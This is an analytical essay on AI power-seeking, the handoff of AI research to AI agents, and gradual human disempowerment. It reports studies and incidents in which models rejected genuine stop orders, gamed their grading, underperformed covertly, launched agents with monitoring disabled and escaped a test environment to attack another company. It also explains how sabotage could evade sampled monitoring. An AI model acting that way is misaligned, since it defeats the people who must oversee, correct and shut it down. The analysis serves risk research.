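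In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) looked for power-seeking that a task didn't require. They put seven models in charge of a simulated Linux computer and gave them ten maintenance jobs in a row, such as creating a user account with limited access. A model could do only the job it was given, or also give itself permanent access to the machine. Some runs included a threat to terminate models that failed too many tests, some a warning that someone would check for shortcuts, some both, and some neither. Each model did ten runs in each of these four conditions, for a total of 2,800 completed tasks.

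An AI judge flagged 51 of the tasks as power-seeking, and human reviewers agreed on 40, or 1.4% of the total. Corrected estimates for individual models ranged from zero to 5.6%. The highest figure, for Gemini 2.5 Pro, partly reflects confusion, because the model tended to start jobs from its queue before anyone had assigned them. Threatening a model with termination didn't by itself increase power-seeking. The judge caught all 40 runs in which the researchers told a model to seek power, which shows that it could recognise blatant cases but is weaker evidence that it would catch subtle ones.

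The models' responses to an order to stop bear more directly on who has effective control. In some runs, the researchers sent a security alert, with the correct code, telling the model to abandon its task. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60% to 70% of these alerts as attempts at manipulation because they arrived as ordinary user messages. GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs, and in one case asked for a type of signed message that didn't exist. Azarm and colleagues recorded these refusals separately from power-seeking, which seems fair, since a model that obeyed anyone with a stolen code would be easy to hijack. But a general can't stop drones that reject his real orders as fake, whatever their motives.

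*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes sabotage tests of a more recent model. Gemini 4 Argon left safety monitoring intact even in tests designed to tempt it to interfere. In rare cases during training, it tried to game its own grading. This is much less serious than sabotage, but it weakens the evidence from tests in general, because a model that games its grading can look better aligned than it is.

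Good behaviour in one setting may not carry over to another. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside AI models, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape the character of Claude, Anthropic's model, have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This counts against Thorstad's expectation that broader training will steadily reduce the range of unintended behaviour. It shows that good conduct in familiar settings is a poor guide to conduct in unfamiliar ones, but not that models will seek power there. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) finds that frontier models are also becoming harder to oversee.

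*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026), the most systematic assessment of the earlier evidence, reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to a loss of control. Three of the reviewers independently rated whether each study measured what it claimed to, covered the whole property, and was likely to hold outside the laboratory. They judged six of the properties "weakly plausible", including self-preservation and strategic deception. The evidence on whether AI systems can copy themselves without help was contradictory, and the evidence on whether they understand their own situation leaned slightly against it.

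"Weakly plausible" describes the quality of the evidence and is not an estimate of probability. The evidence for self-preservation, for instance, came from two studies that put models in artificial crises, where they might have been role-playing. No study scored highly on whether its results would hold in real use. The reviewers also favoured influential studies, which tend to have striking results, so the evidence may be weaker than it looks. But they covered only systems available up to mid-2025 and stress that weak evidence about those systems doesn't refute the theoretical arguments about more capable ones.

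### What a test can reveal about a system in charge

In all of these experiments, a model that seized what it could would have gained almost nothing. Permanent access to a simulated computer gives a model far less power than control of a country would. This matters because, under the inequality, a system that would rebel with a 60% chance of success has good reason to behave when its chance is 5%, and even better reason when it suspects a test.

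Suppose someone thinks a system is equally likely to be trustworthy or to be dangerous, meaning it would take power given a good opportunity. Suppose also that a trustworthy system always passes a given test, and that a dangerous one passes 98% of the time because it sees nothing to gain by misbehaving. After a pass, the probability that the system is dangerous falls only from 50% to about 49.5%. A fail would be far more informative, since only a dangerous system ever fails. Real tests are harder to interpret, because a trustworthy system may also fail through confusion, as Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes did.

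A separate problem is that even rare violations add up when a system makes many decisions. GPT-5.5 took no shortcuts in 168 trials, but that result is consistent with a true rate of around 2%. A system that ran a country's ministries might face a million comparable choices a year, and at that rate it would break the rules 20,000 times. Most of these violations would be harmless, and they might not include any bids for power, but people would struggle to find the few harmful ones.

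Tests can measure some of the quantities in the inequality, even if they can't recreate the situation. Researchers can offer a model better or worse alternatives and see how its behaviour changes, as Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues did. They can also vary an attempt's apparent chance of success, and check whether a model refuses certain actions even when they look safe and profitable. If a model kept refusing while believing the opportunity was genuine, that would be evidence of inhibitions.

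It is much harder to learn how a system would behave after years in a position of authority, when it can accurately assess its own strength and people have forgotten how to do its work. The tasks in *SysAdmin* allowed at most 25 steps each, and those in *Instrumental Choices* involved no lasting institutions and no cooperation between AI systems. Longer and more realistic tests would help, but Uuk and colleagues suspect that responsible research may never be able to reproduce real conditions for the most dangerous properties. Giving a misaligned system control of an army, for example, would be too dangerous a test. Until AI runs larger institutions, the closest substitute is evidence from places where it already does real work with real permissions, including incidents inside AI companies.

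## How AI companies are handing research over to AI

AI companies use their own models to build the next ones, and some publish figures on how much of the work the models do. AI research is therefore the first institution in which outsiders can measure, at least roughly, how much people have handed over to AI. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), written for Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, collects these figures. It tracks the handoff of work, review and decisions separately, and counts the handoff as complete only when AI agents develop their own successors without people directing, executing, reviewing or authorising any of the work.

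### Doing the work

Companies have gone furthest in handing over the work itself. Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic's statement, made when it announced Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, that Claude wrote more than 90% of the code merged into its codebase. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the share was above 80% in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025.

Code is only part of research, so a measure that covers whole tasks is more informative. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* uses a six-level scale, from no AI involvement to full autonomy. More than 90% of Anthropic's research and development work is at or above the level called "AI collaborates", where agents do large chunks of a task under close human direction. One level higher, at "AI leads", agents do most of a task from a general request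 while people supervise, correct and approve. Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. None of the measured work was fully autonomous. About 30,000 agents were at work at any one time.

Pistillo and colleagues infer from the 26% figure that companies are increasingly handing over important decisions to AI, such as whether a model is safe to deploy. The figure doesn't establish this, because by definition a person still approves the output of an AI-led task. It does suggest that people no longer make many of the small decisions during those tasks.

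OpenAI counts agent-workdays, each eight hours of agent running time. In mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 of them for every day of human work, and by November OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026) put the figure at 5.7. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this measures how long agents run, not how much research they produce. The agents' results are still uneven. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours but fail 75% of complex coding tasks related to running trained models.

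All these figures come from the companies, which have a commercial reason to exaggerate what their AI can do and another reason to play down the danger. The most thorough outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

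Anthropic's own account of the risks from automated research may have been too reassuring. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the company's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the report relied on a small staff survey. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

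### Why the human share keeps shrinking

Once AI does most of a process quickly, the steps that people keep account for most of the remaining time. The computer scientist Gene Amdahl described the underlying rule in 1967, and it is now known as Amdahl's law. If people keep a share h of the work, measured by how long it used to take, and AI does the rest s times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

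1 / (h + (1 − h)/s).

If people keep 10% of the work on a 100-day project and AI does the rest 100 times faster, people still need 10 days and AI needs 0.9. The project takes 10.9 days, which is about 9.2 times faster than before. If people keep only 1%, it takes about 2 days, or 50 times faster. Using a faster AI helps much less than reducing the human share. With people still doing 10%, an AI that worked 1,000 times faster than people would raise the overall speedup only from 9.2 times to 9.9.

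A company that left 10% of the work to people would therefore move less than a fifth as fast as a rival that left them 1%. That last 10% would probably be checking work and making decisions, since companies are handing those tasks to AI last. Competition would then put the most pressure on companies to hand over the tasks that keep people in control.

Anthropic reports that Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input and that human code review has become a bottleneck. The company expects that an early advantage could grow into a lasting lead once models help build their successors. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic writes that it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, but that stopping alone would mainly change which developer is ahead.

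Research has sped up much less than the formula might suggest. If Claude did 90% of the work that determines Anthropic's pace, and did it 100 times faster, progress would be nine times as fast, but METR found a factor of about two. Writing code was less than 90% of the job, and experiments also need computing power, which extra labour doesn't supply. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* includes a guess that researchers would have to work about five times faster to double overall progress. Thomas Kwa of METR argues that the eightfold rise in code per Anthropic engineer implies a far smaller speed-up in research, though some of his colleagues disagree. So a company short of computing power has less to gain from removing people than one short of labour.

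### Who checks the agents

Each week, Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agent activity, or one to two in every thousand, and people read about 50 of the flagged records. Pistillo and colleagues calculate from these numbers that human reviewers see at most about one record in a million. For OpenAI's coding agents, they estimate the share passed on for review at between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000.

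These numbers cover only dedicated safety review, and in Anthropic's case only its most-used internal platform. Researchers also look at what their own agents produce. Having people review only a small share of the records isn't necessarily alarming, since a bank's fraud team doesn't read every transaction either. But it makes the review's effectiveness depend almost entirely on which 50 records reach a person.

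Suppose a misaligned agent sabotages 100 pieces of work in one week and the monitors flag 90 of them. If staff picked 50 of the 100,000 flagged records at random, they would have about a 4% chance of seeing any of the 90. Anthropic improves on random selection by having AI systems filter and summarise the flags first. The human reviewers therefore depend on the AI filter, which may have the same blind spots as the agents it screens. Anthropic acknowledges it hasn't extensively evaluated the summaries or the human review that follows. Pistillo and colleagues found no public test of human reviewers at any company.

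AI review can still be better than the human review it replaces. Anthropic has an automated reviewer read every proposed change to its code. The company tested the reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs that human engineers had missed and that later caused incidents on its website.

People couldn't read all the work AI agents produce even if companies wanted them to. OpenAI used about 10,000 agents for 88 hours to resolve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The agents generated 130 billion tokens, the fragments of text that language models produce, which would take one person roughly 3,500 to 4,500 years of full-time reading. Nobody had to read them all, because a computer could verify the finished proof. But no program can verify that a month of AI research has left the next model trustworthy, so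 the volume of unread work matters much more in that research.

### What people still decide

People still make the important decisions. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), they set the company's research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. At the leading companies, chief executives, other senior staff and safety committees make the decisions with the most serious consequences.

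*Atria Dawn* (2026) describes how a team developed an AI system with the help of agents. People made the final choice in 93.4% of decisions about goals or scope and in 85.5% of those about methods and parameters. Over four weeks, however, the daily median number of agent actions per human instruction rose from 11.0 to 28.5. The researchers kept their authority, but each decision came to depend on more work than one person could closely inspect.

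How long this lasts depends partly on whether AI can learn to choose research directions well. In an experiment Anthropic published in April 2026, AI agents worked on how to use a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the performance gap they were targeting. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing power, and they designed every experiment themselves. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

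Anthropic also took 129 moments at which a researcher had gone off course and asked its models what they would have done next. An AI judge preferred the best model's suggestion to the human's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% of the time by April 2026. This comparison favours the models, because Anthropic picked moments when people had chosen badly. At 127 other moments, when the human's next move was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The models have improved, but these results don't show that they have better research judgement than people.

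### The misalignment cycle

Pistillo and colleagues are most concerned that a company will hand its research to an agent without knowing that the agent is misaligned. The agent could corrupt the data that trains the next model, slow down the research meant to make that model safe, or sabotage the tests that would reveal the problem. The company would then use the new model to help develop the one after it, and each misaligned generation would be more capable than the last. Pistillo and colleagues call this a misalignment cycle.

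Some of the conditions for this cycle may already exist. Standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary production models from "Hacker-Opus", a model that Anthropic researchers had deliberately misaligned. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR judged that agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without permission. The cycle might not require a scheming agent. Anthropic warns that the rare misalignment in today's models could compound as those models build their successors, becoming more frequent and harder to understand.

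A simple model shows how much depends on detection. Suppose each new generation has a 5% chance of acquiring a misaligned aim. If developers fix every fault before the next generation, the chance that the tenth generation is misaligned is also 5%. If every misaligned generation passes its fault on, that chance rises to 40%. If developers catch and remove half of the inherited faults each time, the chance levels off at about 9%. The percentages are invented, but they show why sabotaging the tests would matter so much.

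The contest between human and AI control could be decided inside a company's research department, while armies still consist of people who could refuse orders. The models that later command drones or run ministries will descend from the models that do AI research today. If misaligned agents have shaped those descendants, a president who orders a robot army will receive one that already has the wrong aims. A secret loyalty to a chief executive could reach the army in the same way.

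A weakness in this argument is that a misaligned agent would have its own alignment problem. Developers have no reliable way to give a model the aims they want, and the agent might do no better at passing on its own. Weakening a safety test is easier than reproducing a particular goal, so sabotage may be more likely to produce a series of models with different unintended aims and no particular reason to help each other. That would still be dangerous, but very different from one AI system steadily gathering power.

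### The incidents of 2026

Pistillo and colleagues describe a series of incidents in 2026 as the first real cases of bounded loss of control. By this they mean events that could do great damage but that people can still contain, though perhaps at great cost. The incidents involved all the leading AI companies, and all began with systems the companies were using internally.

In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some training in response. It also reports that other OpenAI agents took over a page on a German wiki, and that OpenAI failed to disclose this. Anthropic has published an account of three real-world incidents that arose from its tests of hacking ability, and Meta has said that its AI hacked another company.

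OpenAI has also given a timeline for a smaller incident, in which an agent found an indirect route to a chatbot outside the company. A monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the run two and a half hours after that. This is slow compared with how fast agents work, and Pistillo and colleagues point out that an agent can keep acting in the meantime. But OpenAI was still able to stop the agent when the two were in conflict over whether it would keep running.

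In that sense these systems were far from holding power. Breaking into a server gave an agent access to a machine, but nobody depended on these agents for food, defence or government, and the companies could retrain or delete them afterwards. Models in hacking tests are told to hack, so an attack that spreads beyond the test is weak evidence that a model seeks power, as are the shortcuts models took in experiments on power-seeking.

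Some less dramatic cases are more relevant to the misalignment cycle. OpenAI has reported agents that launched other agents with monitoring disabled, and published a report on covert underperformance in safety research tasks. An agent that wanted to shape its successors would have to do both. OpenAI detected these cases, which is reassuring about its monitors, but any cases the monitors missed wouldn't appear in its reports.

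### Whether delegating work means losing authority

People could keep effective control even if AI wrote all of a company's code and ran all its experiments, provided they could still change the systems' aims or shut them down. OpenAI paused training and decided to stop the agent's run, which suggests that people there still can.

Companies may not be aiming for a complete handoff either. Pistillo and colleagues write that companies expect to complete it in 2027 or 2028, but the automated researcher that OpenAI hopes to build by March 2028 is meant to work under human supervision. OpenAI also writes that rapid self-improvement by AI isn't necessarily something it should pursue. It could therefore meet its target without the handoff that Pistillo and colleagues describe. The competitive pressure would remain, however, and a company could still choose a complete handoff after 2028.

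A person can keep the right to decide and still be steered by AI. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic trial in which researchers secretly gave AI agents an option to favour, and the people working with those agents chose it 86% of the time. Some would presumably have chosen it anyway, so the figure overstates the agents' influence. The agents also didn't gain power in the trial, since they were serving the aims of the researchers who had instructed them. But a misaligned agent could use the same influence to pursue aims that nobody had given it.

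An executive who approves a new model may be relying on tests that AI designed, ran and summarised. The executive can still refuse to release the model, but may have no independent grounds for doing so. How much authority people keep will depend on which decisions companies refuse to delegate, and on whether the people making those decisions can get information that doesn't come from AI. In a stock-market filing in November 2026, Anthropic said it was considering requiring human review and approval of certain decisions as AI takes on more of its research, but it has not yet said which decisions.

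## How institutions come to depend on AI that nobody planned to empower

An AI company that hands its research over to AI can choose which approvals to keep for people, but nobody makes that choice for a whole society. Firms, ministries and households each replace some human work with AI for their own reasons. Together they could strip people of influence, even if every system does exactly what its users ask, no AI seeks power and nobody plans a coup. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known version of this argument.

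Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well today partly because people steer them deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. These institutions also need people to work, fight and pay taxes, so they can't neglect people for long. Kulveit and colleagues think this need, which disappears in the late stage, does more than elections to keep institutions serving people, and that it's easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

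### What kept economies, cultures and states responsive

In the United States, about 60% of national output has gone to workers for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of output. People earn money by working and spend it on things they want, so companies profit by making those things. If AI does the work, households earn less and account for less demand. More of the economy then produces things like computing infrastructure for AI-run companies.

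Rising wages might keep people from noticing the danger in time. In a simplified model from Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise early in automation, then collapse before it is complete. After the collapse, people could still live well on dividends or public payments while controlling a shrinking share of the economy. In a worse case, AI-run companies outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to afford necessities even as the economy booms.

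Because people own the companies, power would probably pass from workers to shareholders at first, not to AI. It would start passing to AI if the owners also left investment, hiring and purchasing to AI systems that work too fast for anyone to supervise. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push owners to do this, much as it pushes AI companies to automate their research.

The change can be sudden for the people affected. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) presents an economic model in which firms that mix human and machine labour gradually reduce their human share as AI improves. But if an industry has already split into human-only and machine-only firms, a small improvement in AI can wipe out all the human-only firms at once, without any manager having to decide to replace staff.

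Important work could drift away from what people want even if every job still has a person in it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, argues that people will face competition from teams of humans and AI assistants before they face it from AI alone. The drift would happen if those teams won business while their output reflected human values less well.

Culture has depended on people because ideas and customs needed human minds to spread. An ideology that ruined the communities holding it tended to disappear along with them, which put a rough limit on how harmful a culture could become. AI systems can now write, recommend and summarise, so an idea could in principle spread among them without benefiting any human community.

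The best example so far is the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which in early 2023 sometimes called itself Sydney and behaved in a moody, manipulative way. Users posted the conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. According to Kulveit and colleagues, a few lines of prompting can bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. The harm was slight and people did most of the spreading, so this is weak evidence that culture could run without them. But it does show a cultural pattern surviving partly because machines reproduce it easily.

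Of all institutions, states have needed people most. Kulveit and colleagues trace public education and wider political rights partly to governments' need for skilled workers and motivated soldiers. By contrast, rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue, have less need to listen to their citizens. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for a "token tax" on AI, extends the comparison to governments that would live on taxes from AI capital. It also says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is badly wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman. Those two governments spend heavily on citizens who have little say in how they are governed, and that may be a better guide to how a state funded by AI would behave. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one, so the source of a government's income alone doesn't determine how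 it behaves.

Relying on one of these institutions to make up for failures in another assumes that the first still has a reason to serve people. If wages collapse, for instance, the state could tax AI profits and support everyone, but citizens would then depend on the state for their income when it no longer depended on them for tax revenue. If the state also regulated AI-made culture to protect people from manipulation, it would gain power over what they read and believe. Companies that had grown rich on AI could lobby against restrictions, much as tobacco companies used their money to influence law and public opinion.

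### One state, step by step

Suppose a democracy raises 80% of its revenue from taxes on work and 20% from taxes on AI companies. A month-long general strike would cost it nearly 7% of a year's revenue in lost taxes on work alone. As AI replaces workers, the government adopts a sensible and popular policy of raising taxes on AI companies and paying the unemployed a generous income. Once AI companies provide 80% of revenue and work provides 20%, the same strike would cost the government less than 2%. The government then has more reason to worry about a few companies leaving than about millions of people refusing to work.

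The government then automates its offices. AI systems assess benefit claims, audit tax returns and draft regulations, faster and more cheaply than officials did. Ministries stop hiring junior staff, so when senior officials retire, nobody has the experience to replace them. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) calls this kind of loss "capability debt". The savings show up in the first year's budget, but the lost expertise goes unnoticed until something breaks and nobody knows how to fix it.

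There is some small-scale evidence of this kind of loss. Chin and colleagues describe an experiment in which people worked on fraction problems with an AI assistant, which the researchers then withdrew without warning. The participants then solved 57% of the test problems, compared with 73% for people who had never had the assistant. A short experiment with fractions can't show what happens to a civil service over a generation, though skills would have far more time to disappear over that period.

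Institutions can reverse their dependence on AI early on. The payments company Klarna introduced an AI assistant that it said did the work of 700 customer-service agents. The company reduced its workforce, found that service had become worse, especially in unusual cases, and began hiring again. It could do this because many people still knew how to do customer-service work. A ministry that tried to return to human staff after 20 years of using AI to assess claims might not find anyone who had ever assessed one by hand.

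Finally, the government automates the police and the army. There are no longer officers or soldiers who could refuse an order to fire on protesters, and AI surveillance may let the government stop protests before they start. Citizens still vote, but they have lost their hold over the state's revenue, its offices and its use of force. The politicians in charge look stronger than before. If the process stopped here, power would be concentrated in human hands without anyone having planned it.

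### Where the rulers lose control as well

An automated army takes power from citizens, but rulers need not lose any as long as they can change the army's instructions or do without it. They are more likely to have lost control earlier, when the ministries let their last experienced officials go. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that an organisation can keep the authority to shut a system down but have no acceptable way to maintain essential services afterwards.

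One way to tell whether a government can still switch off a system in practice is to compare how long the state can survive without it with how long replacing it would take. Suppose the state could last two months without its tax and payment system, and retired officials could restore a manual version in one. The government can then credibly threaten to switch the system off. If restoring a manual version would take three years, the government would still have the legal right to switch the system off, but the state couldn't last until the replacement was ready. A second supplier would help, provided its system didn't have the same fault.

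The AI systems in this story obey the prime minister. If she tells them to change a policy, they change it. They would even comply if she ordered them to train 10,000 officials and return half the ministries to human management, but the country would be slower and poorer than its neighbours for years while it relearned the work. So she can have any particular order carried out and still be unable to get what she wants, which is a safe country run by people.

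A political leader who depends on AI may no longer be choosing policies in any useful sense. Kulveit and colleagues expect politicians to ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is. Voting would continue while the high-level decisions became "disconnected from citizens and even politicians". Dependence alone may be enough to cause this, though an AI could also cause it by deliberately manipulating a leader.

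Rivalry between states makes turning back harder. In a simple model, two states get 3 points each if both keep people in charge of their armies and ministries, and 2 each if both automate fully. If only one automates, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each state does better by automating whatever the other does, so both end up with 2, although both would prefer 3. A state that has already automated faces an even worse choice, because it would be weak while it recruited and trained soldiers.

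Chin and colleagues doubt that the rivalry is always so severe. They suggest that talk of an AI race may be more rhetoric than reality, and that companies selling military AI may exaggerate the threat. If the rivalry were milder, so that automating alone was worth 2.5 points instead of 4, a state that trusted its rival to hold back would do better to hold back too. But it would still automate if it expected its rival to, so exaggerated fears could still cause a race.

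### Losing control without anyone gaining it

Citizens and politicians can both lose control without an AI system gaining it. A government that uses AI to restrict its citizens gains some of the control they lose, but Chin and colleagues point out that several parties can also lose control at the same time.

In a small example from long before today's AI, two booksellers on Amazon used software that set prices automatically. When both offered the same book, the programs drove its price above $23 million. Neither seller could sell the book, and Amazon lost its commission. Nobody wanted this outcome, and it didn't benefit the software.

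Chin and colleagues describe a more recent case in which an AI coding agent at Amazon deleted and rebuilt part of the company's cloud service in December 2025, causing an outage of more than 13 hours. Amazon lost control of its service, and customers could no longer control whatever they ran on it. Such failures could become more widespread if everyone buys AI from the same suppliers. In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of companies' use of language models through programming interfaces.

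In the state described above, the prime minister can't change policy, and the AI systems aren't trying to direct it. Policy results from thousands of separate tasks and from pressure by other states in the same position. The state would have no ruler to overthrow, human or artificial, unless the systems merged into one or the last people able to direct them kept that ability to themselves.

### One large system or many specialised ones

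How likely AI systems are to merge depends partly on economies of scale. In a comment on Hadshar's *New 80k problem profile*, a reader raised the computer engineer Wei Dai's argument that advanced AI will drastically increase economies of scale. Large human organisations put much of their effort into coordination, because their members have different aims and know different things. Copies of a single AI might avoid most of that work.

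A toy calculation shows why this could matter. Suppose each worker produces 100 units a day and coordinating each pair of workers costs 1 unit a day. The best size for the organisation is about 100 workers, because anyone hired after that costs more to coordinate than they produce. If the cost per pair falls to a hundredth of a unit, the best size rises to about 10,000. If it falls to zero, the best size has no limit, and a single AI might end up running an entire economy.

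Hadshar isn't convinced, because removing one limit on size may reveal others. A uniform organisation could be less inventive, and a single flaw could affect all of it at once. She also cites the researcher Eric Drexler, who expects varied collections of specialised AI systems to outcompete one system that does everything. In the toy calculation, these drawbacks would be costs that grow with size, so the best size would stay finite even if coordination were free.

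She adds that economies of scale would produce extreme concentration only if one actor's AI were far ahead of everyone else's. If many countries had similarly good AI and found that a single system worked best, each could adopt one and none would dominate. This is a good answer to the worry that one country or company will take over the world, but it is less reassuring about what happens inside each country. A government whose army, banks and ministries all run on one system depends on that system even if its neighbours are equally strong.

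The current market partly supports both sides. A few companies supply most of the models, as Dai's argument would suggest, but their customers use them for many separate purposes, and nothing coordinates the results. If Drexler is right, rulers could keep control more easily, because they could replace one specialised system at a time. Citizens would gain less, because a government can do without their labour whether one AI replaces it or many do.

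### Whether people would let it happen

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts like this one describe many ways in which one loss of influence speeds up another, but none in which people notice the trend, fight back and stop it. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, Hollywood writers went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI. Many of the workers now under threat are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the machine-breakers were.

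Jedlička also doubts that the whole world would follow the same path. The European Union protects workers more strongly than the United States does, and China's ruling party controls companies and public debate more tightly. He thinks the expectation of advanced AI could cause an upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity", before the technology arrives. If enough people believed machines were about to displace them, they might force governments to redirect or stop AI development, which would keep the prediction from coming true.

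Kulveit and colleagues discuss regulation, redistribution and stronger democracy, and argue that each can backfire, so the charge that nobody considered resistance is a little unfair. They say little about open conflict because they assume an automated security force would suppress it. That is plausible once such a force exists, but people might revolt long before then, when strikes still cost the government money and soldiers can still refuse to fire.

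The strength of Jedlička's objection therefore depends on when unrest breaks out. He grants that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. They also faced a state that still needed human soldiers. He accepts that a failed uprising could strengthen the existing order, and that a society could drift towards disempowerment for a long time before unrest broke out. If the army were automated by then, the unrest would probably come too late. His argument suggests that people are less likely to become dependent without resisting, but it leaves open whether they would win.

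It is also hard to explain why people's loss of influence would be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts disempowerment as an existential catastrophe only if people lose both their influence and every realistic way to restore it. Delegating work doesn't meet that standard, and neither does failing to recover by a certain date. Institutions have learned to manage dangerous technologies before, including aircraft and nuclear power, but they may not adapt quickly enough this time.

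Kulveit and colleagues can answer part of this challenge. Correction normally works because voters, workers or soldiers can punish a government that ignores them, and automation weakens all three. Safer aircraft also helped airlines attract passengers, whereas a state that restores human control may fall behind its rivals. This explains why correction would be difficult, but not why it would remain impossible forever. A country that kept enough trained officials in reserve, for example, could always switch its systems off. The argument that gradual disempowerment is a serious danger is therefore much stronger than the argument that it would be permanent.

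### How far away the late stage is

Most of the economy could still manage without AI. A quarter of US businesses use it, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026), though more than 60% of computing and publishing firms do. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 53% of US employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% use it daily. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that 37% of companies reported any effect on operating profit, no higher than before.

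These surveys measure use of AI, not dependence on it. Staff can use AI every day without their company losing control, provided it could do without AI next week. But a company could be helpless with only one AI system if that system ran its payroll and nobody understood it. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of national output separately from those of labour and capital, and tracking how many major corporate decisions are made mainly by AI systems. It would also help to know how long organisations would need to resume AI's work by hand.

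Armed forces also remain largely human, but they are building organisations for autonomous weapons. The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite its drone efforts. DefenseScoop's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (December 2026) reports that a memo of 30 November set a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating. Chin and colleagues cite reports of autonomous weapons in Libya and Ukraine, and mention an American general who said in 2025 that he used ChatGPT to help with leadership decisions affecting thousands of soldiers. None of this comes close to an army that could fight without people, though a permanent command will have its own reasons to seek more automation.

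The United States and China both say that people should stay in charge. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, China said in its account of the meeting that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, December 2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (November 2026) that no written statement from the talks included this agreement.

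Binding rules for autonomous weapons are further off. Governments agreed in Geneva on 21 November to start drafting international rules, after 13 years of discussion, but left open whether they would be legally binding. The Science Diplomat reports in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026) that the United States had proposed a path to a nonbinding agreement and that Russia has also resisted binding rules. We would expect this if each state wants its rivals to hold back but doesn't trust them to do so.

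Even if both sides kept a promise to involve people in decisions, that might not preserve much human control, because a person can be involved in a decision without examining it. Chin and colleagues give an example from Starbucks in South Korea, where an AI-generated slogan caused a national scandal in May 2026. Seven people had taken part in a four-stage approval process for the promotion, and some reportedly signed off without opening the attachments. An officer with only seconds to approve a target may not examine the decision properly either.

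*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that human control over military AI could decline so subtly that nobody notices until people have given up their authority. It calls for a formal definition of gradual disempowerment in armed forces and suggests tracking it over time. Tracking needs a baseline, which is easiest to record while officers can still plan an operation without AI and compare the results.

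## How a human power grab could hand control to AI

When a society gradually comes to depend on AI, it still has, at least for a while, officials and officers who can notice when something is wrong. Anyone who uses AI to seize power has to get around them from the start. Lukas Finnveden, a research analyst at Redwood Research and one of Davidson's co-authors on *AI-Enabled Coups*, argues that a coup attempt would therefore make it very easy for a misaligned system to take power for itself.

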